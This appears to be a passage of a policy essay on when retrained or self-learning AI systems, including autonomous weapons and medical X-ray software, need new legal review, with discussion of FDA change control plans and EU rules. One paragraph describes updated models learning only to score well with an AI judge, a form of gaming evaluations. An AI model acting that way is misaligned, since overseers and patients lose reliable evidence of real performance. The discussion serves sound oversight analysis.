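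The memorandum doesn't mention modified weapons and gives few clues about how their treatment might change. The update has to account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's other policies, which include "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that an earlier order, on making suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, implied that the department would reassess its existing restraints. Together, these points suggest that the update will require fewer senior reviews.

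The memorandum's clause on suppliers could complicate the trigger for a senior review. The clause covers changes that "materially modify" a system, while under the directive a senior review depends on whether a weapon "substantially" differs. Neither document defines its term. A supplier's update might therefore need the government's permission but not a senior review, and an army that retrained its own model might need a senior review even though no supplier was involved.

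CSIS would rather change what the directive covers. It argues that software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and directs drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. It cites the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026. Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and the armed forces now want it to support a wider range of operations. If such software counted as a weapon once it could select and engage targets by itself, expanding its use this way would be a change of mission under the five tests. At present, an army could install a much better targeting model at headquarters and might avoid a new review because the approved drones had not changed.

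### Material change or review throughout service

Article 36 reviewers disagree about whether they should wait for a trigger before reviewing a weapon again. Australia's 2024 guide to weapons reviews provides for legal review of an autonomous weapon from inception through acquisition and "during its in-service use". Buchan cites three scholars of weapons law, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, for a similar view, but he disagrees with it. He argues that because Article 36 refers to "new" weapons, a state has to review an AI weapon again only after a material change, not continuously.

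The two positions partly address different questions. Buchan is interpreting a treaty, while the Australian guide describes what Australia intends to do, and a state may do more than a treaty requires. Buchan makes the same point about states that consider future law, which he regards as policy rather than an Article 36 duty.

They do conflict over a weapon that learns in service. Buchan's test works best when changes arrive one at a time, each with a date and a person responsible. If a weapon adjusts itself a little on every patrol, the lawyers never receive a change to assess. Buchan acknowledges that even thorough testing has limits for such systems, because they can develop behavior nobody anticipated. He also warns that hackers could reprogram a weapon to attack civilians. An army would notice either problem only if someone checked the weapon regularly.

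Buchan's rule requires much of the work that life-cycle reviewers want, because somebody has to measure the weapon's behavior to know whether a change was material. The remaining disagreement is about who does this. Under Buchan's rule, engineers could do the checking and call the lawyers when the results changed, whereas Australia's rule keeps the lawyers involved throughout. Leaving the checking to engineers is cheaper, which matters when so few states carry out reviews even once, but it depends on the engineers knowing which results have legal significance. Life-cycle reviewers still have to decide how often to look and what would make the lawyers withdraw their approval, and periodic legal review is one way to address this.

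Both sides need a way to tell which changes require a new review. One possibility is to separate changes that help a system pursue a fixed goal more efficiently from changes in its legally relevant behavior. If a drone learns shorter routes between the places it patrols, it does the same job more efficiently, and nothing the lawyers examined has changed. But if it learns that heat under camouflage netting usually comes from a tank, and begins to treat any such heat as grounds for attack, its criteria for identifying a target have changed. The lawyers would then want to know what else could give off heat under netting.

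Optimizing a model toward a fixed goal can change legally relevant behavior. For example, an update to a weapon's model trained to find as many tanks as possible might raise the share of tanks it finds from 80% to 90%, but also raise the share of civilian trucks it mistakes for tanks from 1% to 3%. The engineers would call this an improvement toward the same goal, but the weapon is now three times as likely to attack a given truck. A reviewer who asked only whether the goal had changed would miss this. The distinction between changing the goal and optimizing toward it is therefore useful only if someone also tests the weapon on things it is supposed to leave alone.

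### What cyber weapons suggest about timing

Cyber operators have faced the timing problem for longer. They often adapt a tool to a particular network, and the opening they plan to use may close within days. A central committee that met every few months would be too slow for them.

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, most of the experts concluded that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal legal review. This moves the decision to the people making the change, at the time they make it. The army facing disguised tanks could likewise have a brigade's lawyer assess the new software within hours.

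The solution probably does not carry over well. Engineers are scarce in the field, and Buchan worries that commanders and their advisers may lack expertise in areas such as human rights law. A cyber tool written for one network also has a narrower range of possible victims than a recognition model that scans every vehicle on a battlefield. A good record of the first review could still help the brigade's lawyer. At a 2023 meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which Buchan cites, participants noted that legal advisers who know the conditions a review considered can better tell whether a weapon needs a further review or only ordinary legal advice about its use. If the first review tested the model on trucks and farm vehicles, the lawyer can at least ask for the same tests again.

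### Changes to medical software in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device is the first to decide whether a change needs a new review. For a device that reached the market through the 510(k) process, FDA regulations require a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. Because of the word "could", a company can't wait for evidence of harm. Significant improvements count too. If a retrained X-ray program finds many more collapsed lungs, its effectiveness has changed, and the FDA would want to see the evidence.

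Since "significantly" could mean almost anything, the FDA issued guidance on software changes in 2017, with a flowchart. Put simply, it takes the manufacturer through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the company documents it and needs no new 510(k).
2. Does it only return the device to the specifications of the version the FDA most recently cleared? Again, documentation is enough.
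3. Does it create or alter a hazard, or the cause of one, that could lead to significant harm and that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively? If so, the company needs a new 510(k).
4. Does it require a new or changed safeguard against significant harm? This also calls for a new 510(k).
5. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance that are directly tied to the intended use? If so, the company needs a new 510(k). If not, it usually documents its reasoning and releases the update.

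Retraining the company's X-ray program for the new hospital would bring its performance there back up to specification, but it would also change how the program treats images from every other hospital. The company probably can't rely on the second question, because retraining does more than restore the cleared version. The fifth question is the difficult one for the company. Nearly all of the performance of a program built to flag collapsed lungs is tied to its intended use, and new weights could affect all of it.

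The manufacturer itself decides whether an update needs a new 510(k). If it concludes that the update doesn't, it puts a note in its own files. The FDA may never see that note, or an inspector might read it years later.

High-risk devices with premarket approval face a lower threshold. Their manufacturers must file a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect is significant. A significant change to the software or design usually requires a 180-day supplement, while a smaller one can qualify for a faster "real-time" review. Some manufacturing changes need only 30 days' notice, and changes that don't affect safety or effectiveness can go in an annual report. Manufacturers must therefore decide which procedure applies as well as whether to file, but the lighter procedures give them less reason to pretend that a modest change has no effect.

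### European triggers

European guidance is more specific about software but has a narrower purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, issued guidance on "significant changes" in 2020 and revised it in 2023. It covers older devices that companies may keep selling for a limited time under certificates from before the Medical Device Regulation. If a device's design or intended purpose changes significantly, the company can no longer sell it under the old certificate and must have it certified under the current rules.

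For software, the guidance treats a changed algorithm, a new architecture, a new diagnostic feature or the replacement of a user's input with an automatic control loop as significant. Correcting an error without creating a safety risk, patching a security hole or changing the look of a screen generally isn't significant. These examples are easier to apply than a test of significance alone, but they leave unclear whether retraining a machine learning model changes its algorithm, since a company may keep every line of code and change only the weights. It makes more sense to count the weights as part of the algorithm, because they largely determine the answers. A doctor who gets different answers for the same X-rays would find it hard to accept that the algorithm is the same.

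For the highest-risk devices certified under the current regulation, the manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The wording is close to the FDA's, but a notified body does the review and has its own waiting list.

The AI Act adds another trigger, "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems, which include medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. A change made after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A change that the provider planned and had assessed at the outset is exempt, even if the system keeps learning.

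Under the Act, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for it. A hospital that retrained the X-ray program on its own patients' data could take on a manufacturer's obligations, including an assessment it has no staff to prepare.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the tank weapon.

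The Union uses a very different trigger for general-purpose models. Their developers have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting the model and its training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. As a rough test, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it instead uses a third of the Act's threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model in the Act's "systemic risk" category and 10^23 for others.

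Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so a company modifying it would cross the threshold at 10^24. Fine-tuning the model on medical conversations with 10^20 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, could change how it answers questions about drug doses. Computing power is easy to measure and hard to argue about, but it measures the effort that went into a change, not the effect. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a medical product needs new tests.

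### The two updates under each test

The table applies the tests to the retrained tank sensors and the retrained X-ray program. It assumes that nobody approved either change in advance.

| Test | Update | Does it need a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross guide | Tank sensors | Yes, because the weapon had passed a review and has since changed |
| British statement | Tank sensors | Yes, because recognizing disguised tanks is a new capability |
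| Buchan's material change | Tank sensors | Depends on the facts; yes, if a change in errors on civilian vehicles counts as material |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Tank sensors | Probably, if the weapon picks its own targets and its approval didn't cover disguises; no, if a soldier selects each target or group |
| Australian guide | Tank sensors | Legal review continues in service, with or without an update |
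| FDA 510(k) rule | X-ray program | Probably, because new weights could significantly affect how many cases it misses |
| FDA premarket approval rule | X-ray program, if it were high-risk | A supplement, if the change affects safety or effectiveness |
| European guidance on older devices | X-ray program, if it had an older certificate | Yes, if new weights count as a changed algorithm |
| EU AI Act | X-ray program | Yes, if retraining affects compliance with the Act |
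| EU compute threshold | X-ray program, if built on a general-purpose model | Almost certainly not |

Most of the tests would catch these two updates, since both involve retraining the part of the system that makes the decisions. If the company had never retrained, the X-ray program would have gone on missing collapsed lungs at the new hospital, and most of the tests would not have triggered a review because the program had not changed.

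### Small steps and slow reviews

A substantial change can also go unreviewed if it happens through small updates. Suppose the army retrains its sensors to recognize tanks under tires, then branches, then netting, and then canvas. Each version differs only slightly from the previous one, but by the fourth update, the weapon may be attacking almost any large vehicle with something draped over it. The lawyers may never find a material change if they compare each version with the previous one, but they would almost certainly find one if they compared the fourth with the version they approved.

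Some triggers correctly specify which version to compare a changed system with. The FDA expects manufacturers to compare a device with the version it last cleared and to consider the combined effect of all changes since. Directive 3000.09 makes the comparison with the weapon that officials approved, and the AI Act makes it with the original assessment. Buchan's test doesn't specify a starting point. The British test avoids this problem in theory, because each disguise the weapon learns to recognize is a change in capability, but an army that issues weekly updates would soon be tempted to stop counting each one.

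Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, shows how much a system can change in this way. According to CSIS, volunteers created it in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time, adding tools to keep drones out of each other's way, distinguish friendly from enemy forces and analyze live video with AI. Buchan would exempt mapping terrain from review, but not helping to identify enemy forces. A reviewer looking at each release by itself might have had trouble telling when Delta moved from one to the other.

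Small changes by several organizations can also add up to a large one that none of them intended. For example, a supplier updates the underlying model, the manufacturer rewrites its prompts, and a hospital lowers the score at which the program flags an image. Each might reasonably decide that its own change is insignificant. Nobody is responsible for assessing the combined effect unless the manufacturer knows about all three changes.

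Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also make the reviews slower. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, but if the reprogrammed weapon is substantially different, it needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. No army could complete this process in the hours that the West Point scenario allowed for the disguised tanks.

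The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so testers and lawyers would still have to do their work, but with much less time and nobody above them checking it. If the enemy changes its disguises often enough, these waivers could become routine.

Medical reviews are slow compared with software development, even when they go well. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers, and on a Special 510(k) within about 30. A company that retrained its program every month could have three newer versions by the time the FDA cleared the first. It might respond by updating only once a year, which leaves patients with an older model, or by persuading itself that most of its updates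 aren't significant. The FDA and the EU now also let manufacturers skip a new review for changes that a reviewer approved in advance.

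## Getting planned changes to medical software approved in advance

The company that sells the X-ray program can already guess some of the updates it will want. Hospitals will buy new X-ray machines, and each new customer will have images that could improve the model. Under the ordinary rules, the company would retrain the program, test it and then probably wait months for a new 510(k) clearance. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA's version of a change plan, it can release any update that fits the plan and passes the tests without applying again.

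The FDA therefore approves versions of the program that don't exist yet. It won't see their test results before doctors start using them, so a lot depends on how precisely the plan describes each change and whether the tests would catch a bad change.

### From a discussion paper to section 515C

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. The agency let companies include them in applications for some time before any statute mentioned them, as Al-Faruque reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

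Under section 515C, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k), or a supplement to a premarket approval, for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must stay within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended after a change.

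If a rival names the company's program as the predicate for a similar X-ray program, the section also requires the rival to compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a device could reach the market because it resembled a version that no regulator had examined. If the FDA later clears a new 510(k) for the updated program, that version can serve as a predicate too.

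The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the most detailed account of what belongs in a plan. Unlike section 515C, it isn't binding. The FDA published a draft in April 2023 and the final text in December 2024. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) found few differences between the two, apart from a broader title that covers all AI instead of only machine learning. Healthcare Dive also noted a new section on tracking a plan's versions.

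The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still recommends a plan in three parts. The FDA Group (2025), a consultancy that is not part of the agency, reported in *RA/QA News Roll* that the FDA had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 text had cited the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a document with much the same structure as before, including a flowchart and example scenarios. The technical advice from 2024 therefore probably still stands.

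### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the company intends to make and the reason for it. The company also states whether software will apply the change automatically or a person will release it, how often it expects to issue updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and including only specific changes that the company can test.

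The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make, test and release each change. It first describes how the company will collect new images and decide the correct answer for each one, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For a collapsed lung, this answer might come from the majority view of three radiologists or a CT scan taken the same day.

The company also has to keep the test images from the people developing the model. Otherwise the engineers could keep adjusting the model until it did well on those particular images. The FDA wants most test data to come from several hospitals that didn't supply the training data. It also asks how the company will prevent bias if it uses the same test images more than once, since engineers can learn something about the images from the test results alone.

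The protocol then covers retraining. The company says which parts of the software may change, such as the weights alone or also the architecture, and what will prompt it to retrain. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data, a sign of drift or a scheduled date.

For the performance evaluation, the company chooses its measures, statistical tests and pass marks before it has an update to test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. The company also has to check things that the update wasn't supposed to affect. A retrained program might find more collapsed lungs but raise far more false alarms, so the protocol should include a measure of false alarms and a limit on them.

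The last part of the protocol covers the release. The company explains how it will install the update, what it will tell users, how it will monitor the new version and whether it can go back to the old one. The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan, so that doctors know an update may change how the device performs. The label shouldn't describe planned changes that the company hasn't released, because a doctor might think the device can already do those things.

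The third part of the plan is the impact assessment. In it, the company compares each modified version of the device with the unmodified one, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control. It also considers the changes in combination. For example, supporting a new type of X-ray machine might add a few false alarms, and retraining to catch smaller collapses might add a few more. Each increase could be acceptable by itself, but together they would clutter the radiologist's list.

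### Which changes a plan can cover

The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable for advance approval. A company can retrain a model on new data of the same type to improve its measured performance. It can extend the device to new sources of the same input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs, such as the patient's age. It can also make certain changes to how the device is used, for example by validating it for a subgroup of existing patients for whom there wasn't enough data before.

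The statute requires the device to stay within its intended use, although González and colleagues describe the permitted changes as including slight adaptations in that use. The FDA generally wants the indications for use to stay the same as well, because it finds most changes to them hard to assess in advance. It allows exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the original one.

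One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the X-ray program. A company sells software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves those images up the radiologist's list. Its plan covers retraining the model to find more misplaced tubes and extending it to more X-ray machines. The company then uses the same images to train a model that finds collapsed lungs, and this model is just as accurate. The company still needs a new marketing submission to add this feature, because the plan didn't cover collapsed lungs.

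The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, in which software changes the model with no person involved. It acknowledges that these plans are more complex and suggests that companies set clear limits on how far the changes can go. It also encourages companies to discuss the plans with reviewers before applying.

### A plan for the X-ray program

A compact version of the company's plan might look like this. The numbers are invented.

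| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the weights on new chest X-rays of adults, so that the program also works with three named X-ray machines. The architecture and the score for flagging an image stay the same. |
| Frequency and reach | At most twice a year, with the same version for every hospital |
| Data | Two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements. The engineers who train the model can't open the test images. |
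| Test | Run the cleared version, the latest release and the retrained version on 2,000 images from the machines already supported and 1,000 from the new ones. Half the images in each group show a collapsed lung. |
| Pass mark | On the new machines, the program catches at least 90% of collapsed lungs. On the old machines, it catches at most 2 percentage points fewer than the cleared version. In both groups, it flags at most 10% of the images without a collapsed lung. |
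| Release | Add the new machines and test results to the label, tell hospitals two weeks ahead and keep the old version ready to restore |
| Impact assessment | The main risk is that the program improves on the new machines and gets worse on the old ones. The separate pass mark for the old machines controls this risk. |
| Change the plan can't cover | Telling hospitals that an X-ray shows no collapsed lung, so that no radiologist needs to read it |

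The last row describes a new intended use. The FDA cleared the program to set the order of a radiologist's work, and the company would now be using it to replace some of that work. Even perfect test results wouldn't bring this change within the plan.

Suppose the cleared version catches 91% of collapsed lungs on the old machines and 78% on the new ones, while the retrained version catches 87% and 93%. Across all 1,500 images with a collapsed lung, the number of missed cases falls from 200 to 165, so the update looks like an improvement. But it fails, because it loses four points on the old machines. If the company had written a single pass mark for all the images together, the same update could have passed, and patients at the original hospitals would have been worse off. When the FDA reviews the plan, it therefore has to check how the company divides up the results as well as how high it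 sets the pass marks. (A real plan would also allow for chance differences between samples.)

### When an update fails or the plan needs to change

Under the FDA's guidance, the company must commit in its plan to record such a failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted image files. The guidance doesn't set a limit on how many retrained versions the company may try.

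If the company wanted to give the failed version only to the new hospital, where it would help, it would probably need a new 510(k), because its plan promised every hospital the same version. The plan could have allowed for local versions from the start by explaining which conditions call for one and how the company would test each.

A manufacturer also departs from its plan if it makes a permitted change in the wrong way. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission before release. A company that released the software without one could be selling its device illegally.

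To change the plan itself, the company generally has to file a new submission with the revised plan, because the FDA expects most amendments to affect safety or effectiveness significantly. Reviewers concentrate on what has changed. A Special 510(k), the faster procedure, may be enough if well-established methods exist for evaluating the amendment. Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA includes in its authorization letter to identify which text applies. If the FDA and the company can't agree on a plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

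### Japan, the European Union and the international forum

Japan started a similar scheme in September 2020, more than two years before Congress passed section 515C. The scheme, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), isn't limited to AI. A manufacturer asks the regulator to confirm a plan for future improvements. Once the plan is confirmed, the manufacturer can make those improvements by notifying the regulator in advance, instead of applying for approval of each one.

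The notice is the most useful difference from the American system. A company with a cleared predetermined change control plan (PCCP) generally documents each planned update in its own files and releases it, so the FDA might not know which version hospitals are running. A notice gives the regulator a chance to ask questions before the update affects patients, though it isn't a second review.

To use the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn has to determine the changes to the system and its performance by the time of the first conformity assessment. The provider also has to document these changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The Act doesn't set out a detailed protocol like the FDA's, so notified bodies will have to work out how much evidence is enough. These rules don't apply to medical AI yet.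 When they do, the exemption will remove only the AI Act's requirement for a new conformity assessment, and a manufacturer might still need its notified body to approve the change under the Medical Device Regulation.

Regulators have also tried to agree on a common approach through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its final document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published on August 6, 2026, has the same three parts as the FDA's guidance, with slightly different names, but covers medical software in general. Under it, plans should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life.

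The document imposes no requirements and doesn't list acceptable changes. Its most practical passages describe how countries differ. Some may not accept plans at all, and some may not allow versions tailored to a single hospital or patient. Others may let a manufacturer make small amendments to a plan without new authorization. Countries also disagree about which changes need a review. If retraining needs no new review in one country, for example, a company gains nothing by including it in a plan there.

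Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) refers to the "burgeoning global adoption" of these plans. The IMDRF document from a year later is more cautious. A company that sells the X-ray program in four countries might get a plan approved in each, with different limits, and then have to hold back an update in some countries or maintain several versions.

### How companies use the plans

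It is unclear how many authorized devices have a plan. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) counted 1,247 devices on the FDA's AI list in December 2025, but most discussion of that list concerns AI devices in general. However, the FDA's 510(k) database shows whether the agency authorized a plan for each device.

The plan for Contour ProtégéAI+, made by GE HealthCare's subsidiary MIM Software, is an example of what a real plan can cover. Before a patient has radiation therapy, staff outline the organs on a scan so that they can direct the beam at the tumor and away from healthy tissue. The software draws these outlines automatically on CT and MR scans, and trained staff check and correct them. It isn't intended to find or outline tumors.

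The FDA cleared an earlier version in February 2025 through a Special 510(k) that took 27 days and included no plan. The FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 on March 27, 2026, this time with a plan for five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MR scans
- new models for cone-beam CT images, a type of scan made on the treatment machine, from three named Elekta systems
- retraining with better training data
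- retraining on a neural network architecture that the FDA has already cleared
- applying existing CT models to the cone-beam images

This review took 179 days, including any time spent waiting for the company. The plan may have slowed the review, but version 2.0 also had a new model for brain scans and a new architecture for male pelvis scans, so it isn't possible to say how much of the time was due to the plan.

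The first item on the list lets the company add whole new models, and the plan names the specific models and organ outlines to come. The product's indications already cover structures in various parts of the body, so outlining another organ is more of the same task. The feeding-tube company in the FDA's example had a narrower product, so adding even one condition was outside its plan. A manufacturer with broad indications can fit more into a plan, just as an army with a broadly worded approval can make more changes before it needs a senior review.

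GE's tests use two measures. The Dice score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the software and an expert each mark 100 points of a scan as belonging to the bladder and 90 are the same, the score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 100), or 0.9. The second measure, the average distance between the edges of the two outlines, is useful because an outline with high overlap can still stray at one edge, perhaps toward an organ that the beam should avoid.

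If a released model already outlines the organ, the new model must pass a non-inferiority test showing that it is not worse than the most recent release by more than a set margin. If there is no earlier model, the company uses recommendations from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and the pass marks of two similar products, one from GE and one from a competitor.

GE HealthCare (2026) told customers that the plan would let it "iterate more quickly". That is plausible, but the announcement came only ten weeks after the clearance and gives no results from updates made under the plan. The public evidence so far shows that the FDA will approve a fairly ambitious plan, but not how well the plan works in practice.

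### Companies that check their own updates

The most obvious objection to these plans is that the company runs the test, judges the results and then releases the product. The FDA is open about this. The protocol is meant partly to ensure that the company produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the agency and keeps it in its own records. If the company later files a submission for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate.

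In an ordinary 510(k) review, the manufacturer also chooses the hospitals, runs the tests and writes up the results. For a smaller update, it can decide for itself that no 510(k) is necessary. A plan is stricter in one respect, because the company has to commit to a test and a pass mark before it knows the results. This makes it harder to dismiss a measure as unimportant after the update does badly on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, calls the PCCP "the standout" in the FDA's system because it sets the limits of acceptable change in advance.

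Under a plan approved in advance, a company can release an update without an outside reviewer seeing the test results first. A reviewer might notice that the test images were unusually easy, or that the company had tried twenty retrained versions until one passed by luck. GE's summary mentions outside medical professionals as well as the company's own testers, which helps, but the company still decides whether to release.

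The FDA can refuse a plan if it distrusts the manufacturer's quality system, but this power is weaker for 510(k) devices, which include nearly all medical AI products. For a device with premarket approval, the agency must deny the plan if the manufacturer's methods don't conform to the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if the failure to conform is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health. Inspections could partly make up for this, but a ProPublica analysis cited by The FDA Group in September 2025 found that the FDA had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections and that its device center had shrunk by more than 20%.

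Self-checking is more doubtful when another AI model does the checking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers "judges", language models that score a medical system's answers and help developers choose which update to release. If engineers select the version that a judge scores highest, that score is weak evidence that patients will benefit, because the version may have learned only to score well with that judge. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update under the plan's protocol. The FDA's guidance calls for sequestered test data and a justified reference standard, but sets no standard for validating a judge. The proposal is untested, and the paper acknowledges that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

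The independent evaluation seems worth requiring anyway, at least where the correct answer is a matter of opinion. The company can check a diagnosis of a collapsed lung against a CT scan, so an outsider could repeat the test and expect the same result. It is much harder to settle whether a chatbot gave a worried patient good advice, and a company that controls both the update and the definition of a good answer could easily fool itself. For the X-ray program, an advance notice like Japan's, with the test results attached, would restore much of the outside scrutiny without another long wait.

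### Changes that nobody foresaw

Another objection is that a company can't plan for the updates that matter most. In 2019, no manufacturer of a chest X-ray program would have had a plan for COVID-19. A manufacturer also can't plan for a supplier's unannounced changes to the general-purpose model underlying its software.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software under its plan. The software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, but the new version unexpectedly predicts instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this or add it to the indications without a new submission, because the protocol contains no method for testing predictions. A hospital that acted on the predictions would want them tested first.

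One reply is that a company can foresee a type of change without foreseeing the details. In the FDA's example of software that analyzes skin lesions, the plan sets minimum specifications for the phone's camera instead of naming specific phones, so the company can add phones that didn't exist when the FDA approved the plan. The plan still doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras, because they produce a different kind of image. The X-ray company could similarly specify the resolution and image format of new machines instead of naming three.

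The more a plan covers, the harder it is for a reviewer to judge whether one set of tests is enough, and both the FDA and IMDRF advise companies to keep their plans narrow. A camera specification can also leave out something that later proves important, such as how a new phone automatically brightens skin. The company would discover this only if its tests included enough images from that phone.

IMDRF suggests that a company worried about delaying its launch could leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with the first change to the product. By then, the company would also know more about what goes wrong in hospitals. GE's software roughly followed this path, with no plan in the February 2025 version and one in the next.

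The plan is optional, and a company can always file an ordinary submission for a change it didn't foresee. The objection therefore holds for new diseases and new functions, where a plan saves no time. It is weaker for routine retraining and support for new equipment, which make up most of GE's plan. The X-ray company's problem at the new hospital was also of this kind.

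## Approving a weapon that will change in service

The X-ray company decides when to update its program. But an army that encounters disguised tanks may need new software the same day, and a weapon that learns in service changes by itself. In either case, the lawyers have to approve a weapon that will behave differently after they approve it.

### Whether a later review comes too late

One solution is to keep reviewing the weapon after it goes into service. This idea has gained support among specialists in weapons law, but a serious objection is that these reviews can come too late. Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If a weapon learns on Monday to treat farm vehicles as tanks and lawyers examine it on Friday, they may find and correct the fault, but the weapon will have spent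 four days choosing targets in a way that nobody reviewed.

Armies already accept that weapons sometimes malfunction in ways no reviewer foresaw. Changes caused by learning are harder to excuse, because the designers intended the weapon to learn and knew when they sent it out that its behavior would change.

A late check still has some legal value, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. A commander who never looks at what a weapon has learned would struggle to show that they had done so. But that duty concerns attacks, and meeting it doesn't make up for a missing review of the weapon.

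A better approach is for each review to cover the weapon's present behavior and everything it could reasonably come to do before the next review. If reviewers manage this every time, the weapon never acts in an unreviewed way, and the reviews together cover a learning weapon as fully as a single review covers a rifle.

### Reviewing what the weapon could learn

This answer amounts to a condition on two sets of behaviors. Let A be the set that the reviewers have examined and found lawful within the weapon's operating limits. Let R(t) be the set that the weapon could reasonably show at any point up to time t after the review, including its behavior on the day of the review. If the next review takes place at time T, the condition is:

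R(T) ⊆ A

In words, everything the weapon could do before the next review must be something the reviewers have already found lawful.

For example, a weapon that shoots at vehicles may learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. If the reviewers considered this behavior and found that it put nobody else at risk, it is in A and the weapon can learn it without another review. If the weapon learns to fire at targets closer to civilians than the reviewers considered, that behavior is outside A, even if the weapon now destroys more tanks.

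The condition also narrows the disagreement between Buchan, who would review a weapon again only after a material change, and supporters of life-cycle review. A weapon that stays within A has changed only in ways the lawyers assessed beforehand, so it arguably hasn't changed materially.

R(t) can only grow with time, because anything the weapon could learn in ten days it could also learn in twenty. A short interval may therefore satisfy the condition when a longer one doesn't. Suppose a weapon mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks on the day of the review, and the reviewers would accept up to 2% under its operating limits. After each patrol, the weapon tests itself on stored images and rejects any change that raises the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. It can then make at most ten patrols before the next review, which is five days at two patrols a day. If a review takes three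 days, the reviewers have to start after two, or the army has to switch off learning while they work.

Patrols are a better unit than days for scheduling reviews. A weapon in a hangar learns nothing, while one in heavy fighting may encounter more new situations in a morning than in the previous month. A calendar-based schedule would review the idle weapon too often and the active one too rarely.

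The army can lengthen the interval by restricting what the weapon learns, which makes R(t) smaller. If it halved the permitted increase to 0.05 points, the weapon could make twenty patrols. The reviewers could also enlarge A by examining more behaviors in advance, but this takes a lot of evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* points out that learning weapons need far more testing and data than older ones, whose software stayed the same in the field.

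US Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify how often the military should re-evaluate models that keep learning, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

Reviewers also need to define "reasonably" with a number, or at least agree on what it means, because they can't be certain that a weapon will stay within A. Suppose they accept a 1% chance that one vehicle will leave A before its next review. If the army has ten vehicles that learn separately, the chance that at least one will do so is nearly 10%, so a review interval that is safe for one vehicle may be too long for a fleet.

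### When no interval is short enough

In the truck example, the error rate rises slowly, but learning can also produce sudden changes. If a weapon could learn from one patrol that anything warm under a net is a tank, even a daily review might come too late. The army would have to prevent that kind of learning.

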